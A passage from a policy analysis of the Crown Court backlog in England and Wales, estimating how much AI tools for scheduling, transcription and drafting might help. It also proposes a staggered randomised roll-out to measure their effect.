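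This shift makes Leveson's proposal for AI transcription more important. If magistrates try more serious cases and defendants need permission to appeal, more people will depend on an accurate record of what witnesses said. The magistrates' courts don't routinely make one yet. Ministers would be wise to have the recording equipment working before they restrict appeals, and then see how well AI can transcribe the recordings.

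### Can efficiency work without fewer juries?

Leveson said the courts needed money, structural reform and efficiency together. Lammy agreed in February, telling Parliament that backlogs would keep rising even with record funding and no cap on sitting days. In October, Norris called structural reform "crucial" but dropped its best-known part, and said backlogs would still fall. Both could be right only if the reforms left in the Bill are large enough to reduce the backlogs.

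The Criminal Bar Association had rejected Leveson's argument from the start. Its leaders pointed out that none of the 135 recommendations in Part II depends on the Bench Division. They are right that a court can repair its microphones or get prisoners to hearings on time without changing who decides guilt. But Leveson argued that such measures would not save enough time by themselves, and the barristers' point doesn't show that they would.

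The barristers had better evidence from the Crown Courts at Liverpool and Nottingham, where judges' active case management has reduced the number of cases that need a trial. They see this as proof that courts can cut backlogs substantially and keep juries. Two courts aren't enough to show that this would work at all 77 Crown Court centres, since others may have fewer lawyers or a harder mix of cases. But they do show that courts can make some of the savings without new law or AI.

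Leveson wrote that "Juries are not to blame for the open caseload", a line the barristers quoted. He wanted fewer jury trials because the alternatives would take up less of the Crown Court's time. His team's estimate of 9,000 sitting days saved a year does not fit ministers' current plans, which no longer include the Bench Division but would end the right to insist on a jury for far more offences than he proposed. If the remaining reforms save less than that, ministers will have to make up the difference through extra sitting days or greater efficiency.

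## How much of the backlog could AI remove?

Nobody has measured how many extra cases AI helps the Crown Court finish. On fairly optimistic guesses about scheduling, the backlog might be about 5% smaller after five years than it would otherwise be. Tools that save police and probation officers time may do a lot of good without reducing the backlog, and some could increase it.

### How many more cases must the courts finish?

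The backlog grows when the Crown Court receives more cases than it finishes:

change in open cases = cases received − cases finished

The Crown Court received 28,234 cases and finished 27,837 in the three months to June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice. It would have had to finish 397 more, or 1.4%, to match the number it received.

Halving the backlog in five years is much harder. The courts would have to keep up with new cases and also clear about 8,100 old ones a year. If cases kept arriving at the spring rate, completions would have to rise by 8.7%, or nearly 9,700 cases a year.

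One quarter's figures are a weak basis for a forecast, and how much of the backlog AI could remove depends heavily on how many cases arrive. The rises in the table are relative to the spring rate of completions, about 111,000 a year.

| Cases received | Rise needed to stop growth | Rise needed to halve the backlog in five years |
|---|---|---|
| At the spring 2026 rate (about 113,000 a year) | 1.4% | 8.7% |
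| At the spring rate, then growing 2% a year | 7.7% on average | 14.9% on average |
| At the 2025 level (about 121,000 a year) | 8.4% | 15.7% |

The courts can't choose which row applies to them. In April, MPs considered a clause that would have made the Lord Chancellor publish targets for cutting the backlog. Hansard's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Twelfth sitting) Debate* (2026) records Sackman's reply that her department and HMCTS are "downstream" of arrests and charging decisions, which they don't fully control.

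AI could also increase the number of cases. Ministers expect PoliceAI to save officers time. If officers spend some of that time catching more burglars, victims will be better off, but the Crown Court will have more trials to hold. A 2% rise in cases received would have more than doubled the spring shortfall.

### Why saved hours are not finished cases

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court has enough courtrooms for 12 trials a week, enough staff for 11, enough judges for 10 and enough barristers for 8. Every trial needs all four, so the court can hold only 8:

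trials held = the smallest of (courtrooms, staff, judges, barristers)

If AI lets each judge do a tenth more work, the court has enough judges for 11 trials but still holds 8, because it only has enough barristers for 8. If AI does the same for barristers, the court can hold almost 9, provided they use the time for Crown Court trials rather than better-paid work. Once there are enough barristers for 10 trials, saving more of their time doesn't add any, because there are only enough judges for 10.

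In real courts, a missing barrister may hold up a trial one day and a missing juror the next, so saving almost anyone's time will occasionally help. But the gain in trials will usually be much smaller than the hours saved would suggest.

The effect on the backlog also depends on whether the saved time comes in usable blocks. A judge who saves 20 minutes on her emails can't start another trial in that time. She might read the next file more carefully or go home on time, which are both worthwhile but don't reduce the caseload.

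A shortage of lawyers seems to be the main constraint in many places. Leveson told MPs that paying for more sitting days would not reduce the backlog by itself, because too often no barrister or prosecutor was available (New Law Journal's *Leveson gives evidence on criminal court reform* (2025)). The UK government similarly says in its policy paper on the Courts and Tribunals Bill that even with more money, the courts could not keep up with projected demand, because the supply of judges, lawyers and other legal professionals is limited. If so, software that helps lawyers prepare should reduce the backlog more than software that helps office staff, although it would not let a barrister appear in two courtrooms at once.

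| What is short | AI tools that might help | What else has to happen before more cases finish |
|---|---|---|
| Courtrooms | Predictions of which trials will be ready | Another trial is ready to use the empty room |
| Judges | Transcripts, summaries, help with emails | Judges sit on more days, or hearings get shorter |
| Barristers and solicitors | Searches, summaries and chronologies | Lawyers take on more Crown Court work |
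| Court staff | Email sorting, listing support | Staff use the time to fix problems before trial |
| Prisoner transport | Almost none | Vans arrive on time, or the hearing is by video |
| Interpreters | AI interpreting at minor hearings | The hearing would otherwise have been adjourned |
| Early guilty pleas | Faster review of the evidence | Guilty defendants stop waiting |

Several of these shortages have remedies that do not require AI. For example, the Ministry of Justice announced in October that courts can now transfer cases digitally to judges anywhere in the country, so a judge with a free day in one city can deal with work from another.

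Late pleas may be the biggest opportunity in the table. At the spring rate, about 9,600 trials a year crack, many of them because the defendant pleads guilty. If AI helped the police find the CCTV of the alleged burglar in a week instead of six months, his solicitor could show it to him before the plea hearing, and he might plead guilty then. But he would still have a reason to delay if he were on bail and his trial were two years away.

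Defendants have less reason to delay a guilty plea as the queue gets shorter. Any measure that cuts waiting times should therefore bring some guilty pleas forward, which frees more court time and cuts waiting times again. A small gain from AI could grow in this way, and so could one from repaired lifts or extra barristers. It would be very hard to tell how much each had contributed to the improvement.

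### A rough estimate for scheduling

Scheduling is the easiest use to quantify. The Crown Court has about 7,500 ineffective trials a year and finishes roughly one case per sitting day, assuming 110,000 sitting days a year. That average includes guilty pleas, which take far less time than trials. Nobody knows how many ineffective trials a tool could prevent, or how much court time each one wastes, since judges often find other work when a trial doesn't go ahead. The first two columns below are therefore guesses.

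| Share of ineffective trials prevented | Court days recovered for each | Days gained a year | Share of sitting days | Fewer open cases after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 190 | 0.2% | 900 |
| 10% | 1 | 750 | 0.7% | 3,800 |
| 25% | 1 | 1,900 | 1.7% | 9,400 |
| 25% | 2 | 3,750 | 3.4% | 18,800 |

The final column compares the backlog with what it would have been without the tool. The 5% figure comes from the second row and is already generous for a first version, because many trials fail when no barrister is available or a witness is ill. To reach the figure in the last row, the tool would have to prevent a quarter of all ineffective trials and save two full days each time. That seems unlikely without a lot of help from people such as the new case coordinators, and much of the reduction could then be due to them.

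The gain in the third row would still be enough to offset the backlog's growth at the spring rate. The courts complete nearly as many cases as they receive, so a gain of one or two per cent matters. The estimate leaves out better predictions of trial length and any time that disclosure tools save in court, because there are no figures for either.

Leveson's team expected his structural proposals to free up 9,000 sitting days a year, twelve times the gain in the second row.

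### What the official models include

The UK government's *Criminal Court Reform* factsheet projects that, without action, the open caseload would pass 130,000 by 2030 and 200,000 by 2035. That means growth of at least 10,000 cases a year in the first few years, whereas the actual rise in the first half of 2026 was 367. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ministers had by then put more money in, and the projection assumes they had not. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) calls the recent improvement in criminal justice "fragile progress", which seems about right.

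The projections suggest that the Crown Court would fall well short of demand even if it sat as often as it could. This predicted shortfall was the main argument for changing who gets a jury. According to the Law Gazette, the Ministry of Justice says the projections have been independently audited.

None of the published savings, including those 9,000 days, depends on AI. The UK government's impact assessment for the Bill says that reform, efficiency and investment are all necessary, but it covers only the structural reforms. On a public website about its plans, the Ministry of Justice charts the caseload without extra investment, with extra investment, and with both extra investment and reform. It adds that "we hope to see" the backlog return to a sustainable level as the ministry modernises the courts and improves productivity, presumably in part through AI.

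Sackman was franker about the limits when she defended the jury proposals. She said that investment and efficiency alone "will make a dent" but would not bring the backlogs down (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Sarah Sackman contributions to the Courts and Tribunals Bill 2024-26*). The Bar Council (2026) asked the government to start with efficiency measures that courts could use at once, because their results would change the modelling. There is some sense in this, since a measured gain from a listing tool would be a better basis for a forecast than a guess by a minister or barrister.

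The barristers' case against the jury plans offers a useful yardstick for AI. The Criminal Bar Association's *The CBAs Nutshell Guide to the Courts and Tribunals Bill 2026* (2026) took from the impact assessment a saving of 5,000 sitting days a year, about 3.5% of the Crown Court's workload. It said that someone who now waits a year for a rape trial might get one about a week sooner. (It also thought the 5,000 was unreliable, partly because of an assumption that the trials affected last 6.25 days on average.)

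The calculation of a week's saving seems to leave out how the saving adds up when it repeats every year. A Crown Court that finished 3.5% more cases would finish about 3,900 extra a year and 19,500 over five years, nearly a quarter of today's backlog. A tool that added only 1% would make little visible difference at first, but would leave about 5,600 fewer open cases after five years. Critics are wrong to dismiss small percentage gains, whether they come from AI or from changes to jury trials.

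Most of the modelled saving probably remains after the October retreat on juries, provided magistrates can cope with the extra work. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had judged the government's modelling approach sound but the savings uncertain. It reported the government's estimate that about a third of Crown Court trials would move to the magistrates' courts, and that a judge alone would hear about a quarter of the rest. Ministers have kept the first change but dropped most of the second. Moving a trial to the magistrates' courts frees all of its Crown Court time, whereas holding it without a jury frees only some.

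Norris says the backlog will start falling in this Parliament, which can last until 2029. Lithgow reported his argument that judge-only trials would have been "complicated to implement" and would have slowed the rest of the package. That may be true, but the Ministry of Justice gave no new projection when it announced the change on 4 October, or in its press release on Leveson eight days later. In November it added a paper on the magistrates' courts to the Bill's documents. Checking Norris's forecast for the Crown Court would require a revised model that leaves out the jury changes and shows the efficiency gains separately.

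### How good is the evidence on time saved?

In June 2026 Lammy said AI would save "thousands of days" of Ministry staff time, according to Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026). One tool could meet that claim with a very small saving per meeting. Officials assumed that Justice Transcribe saved ten minutes in each of its 1.2 million probation meetings, which adds up to about 27,000 working days. Saving one minute per meeting would still add up to about 2,700.

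These are also days of staff time, mostly in probation, and are easy to confuse with sitting days because the names are similar. They may still help the courts if probation officers finish pre-sentence reports sooner. The Ministry could check this by counting late reports before and after officers got the tool.

*No Man's Hand* (2024) shows why it is worth measuring the time AI saves instead of assuming it. Adams and colleagues randomly assigned AI drafting software to patrol officers in an American police department and timed their report writing. The software made no significant difference to how long the reports took. Language models have since improved so much that the result is now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still good.

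Newer results are better, though more mixed. AI sped up video redaction, most of the law students' tasks and statement drafting in Hertfordshire, where checking used up part of the time saved. But these results cover single tasks, and nobody tracked whether the police cases finished sooner.

The widest survey of the evidence, Sargeant's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) for the Nuffield Foundation, reaches a similar conclusion. It found 45 AI tools in use or development in administrative, civil and family justice. Evaluations mostly rely on staff's own reports of their time savings and satisfaction. They don't independently test whether people's legal problems, or the system as a whole, moved faster.

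Only seven of the 45 tools had any public evaluation data (Jones, 2026, *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*). Twelve of the 45 were for courts and tribunals, doing work such as transcription and listing. Suppliers and agencies made many claims for their tools but did not publish how they had reached those claims.

Sargeant did not review the criminal courts, so her figures can't show how well the tools Leveson wants have been tested. But she says that criminal justice also has fast adoption, self-reported results, internal evaluation and untested human oversight. The secrecy around the listing pilots and the assumed ten minutes in probation fit her description.

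Her main complaint is that evaluators measure efficiency and neglect fairness. She found no British study of what happened to people whose cases AI had helped to process. This also matters for the backlog, because a court can finish more cases by handling them worse. If the alleged burglar pleads guilty after a bad translation, the court records one more completed case. The error may lead to an appeal a year later, or it may never be challenged.

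### A trial that could show an effect

Leveson recommended that the government build evaluation into his reforms from the start, including a baseline. The baseline has to be measured before every court has a tool, because afterwards nobody can measure how long the work took without it. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* also tells departments to establish a baseline early, and to design experiments that can show whether a tool affects some groups differently from others.

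The listing pilots in Preston and Isleworth will probably be too small to show an effect on trials. An average Crown Court centre has about 100 trials a quarter, so two have about 200. If 25% of trials are normally ineffective, chance could move their combined quarterly rate by about six percentage points either way. A tool that prevented one in ten ineffective trials would lower the rate by only 2.5 points. Over a full year, chance could still move the rate by about three points either way.

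The pilots can still show whether listing officers find the tool usable and whether its predictions come true, which are sensible things to learn first. But the criteria Sackman gave Parliament include the use of court capacity, not the number of cases finished. She said any later evaluation would follow Government Social Research standards, the civil service's rules for research. That evaluation would be the time to add the number of cases finished.

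A staggered roll-out would give a much clearer answer. HMCTS could divide the 77 Crown Court centres into seven groups of eleven and give the tool to a new group every two months, in random order. During the roll-out, researchers could compare courts that had the tool with courts still waiting for it, and compare each court's results before and after it got the tool. Random order matters because enthusiastic, well-run courts tend to volunteer first, and they might have improved without the tool.

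A staggered start matters even more now because so much else is changing. The new listing rules took effect in October, case coordinators are arriving, and the cap on sitting days has gone. If HMCTS introduced the tool everywhere in January and ineffective trials fell by spring, it could not tell which change had worked. With a staggered start, national changes would affect courts with and without the tool at the same time. HMCTS would still have to keep the arrival of coordinators separate from the arrival of the tool, or it could not tell their effects apart.

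Neighbouring courts that share barristers would need to start using the tool at the same time. Otherwise a court with the tool might fill its courtrooms by taking barristers from its neighbour, and comparing the two courts would make the tool look more effective than it is.

The main measure should be cases finished per sitting day, adjusted for the mix of cases, since a court can raise its total by doing the short ones first. Researchers should also record ineffective trials and their causes, and waiting times in each priority tier. They should count hours of work for every agency involved, because a tool that saves the police an hour but adds one for the CPS saves no time overall.

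Researchers would need to measure mistakes differently, because appeals are rare and can take a year or more, so a trial of this length would probably miss a rise in them. They could check a random sample of AI summaries and transcripts against the originals and count the errors that might have changed a decision. They could also follow the appeals for several years afterwards. Calder and colleagues have already classified the risks that police language tools pose to the progress of a case, which would help researchers decide what to look for.

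HMCTS could introduce a new tool to courts in random order with very little delay. It couldn't train the staff of 77 centres in the same week, so some courts will have to wait whatever the order.
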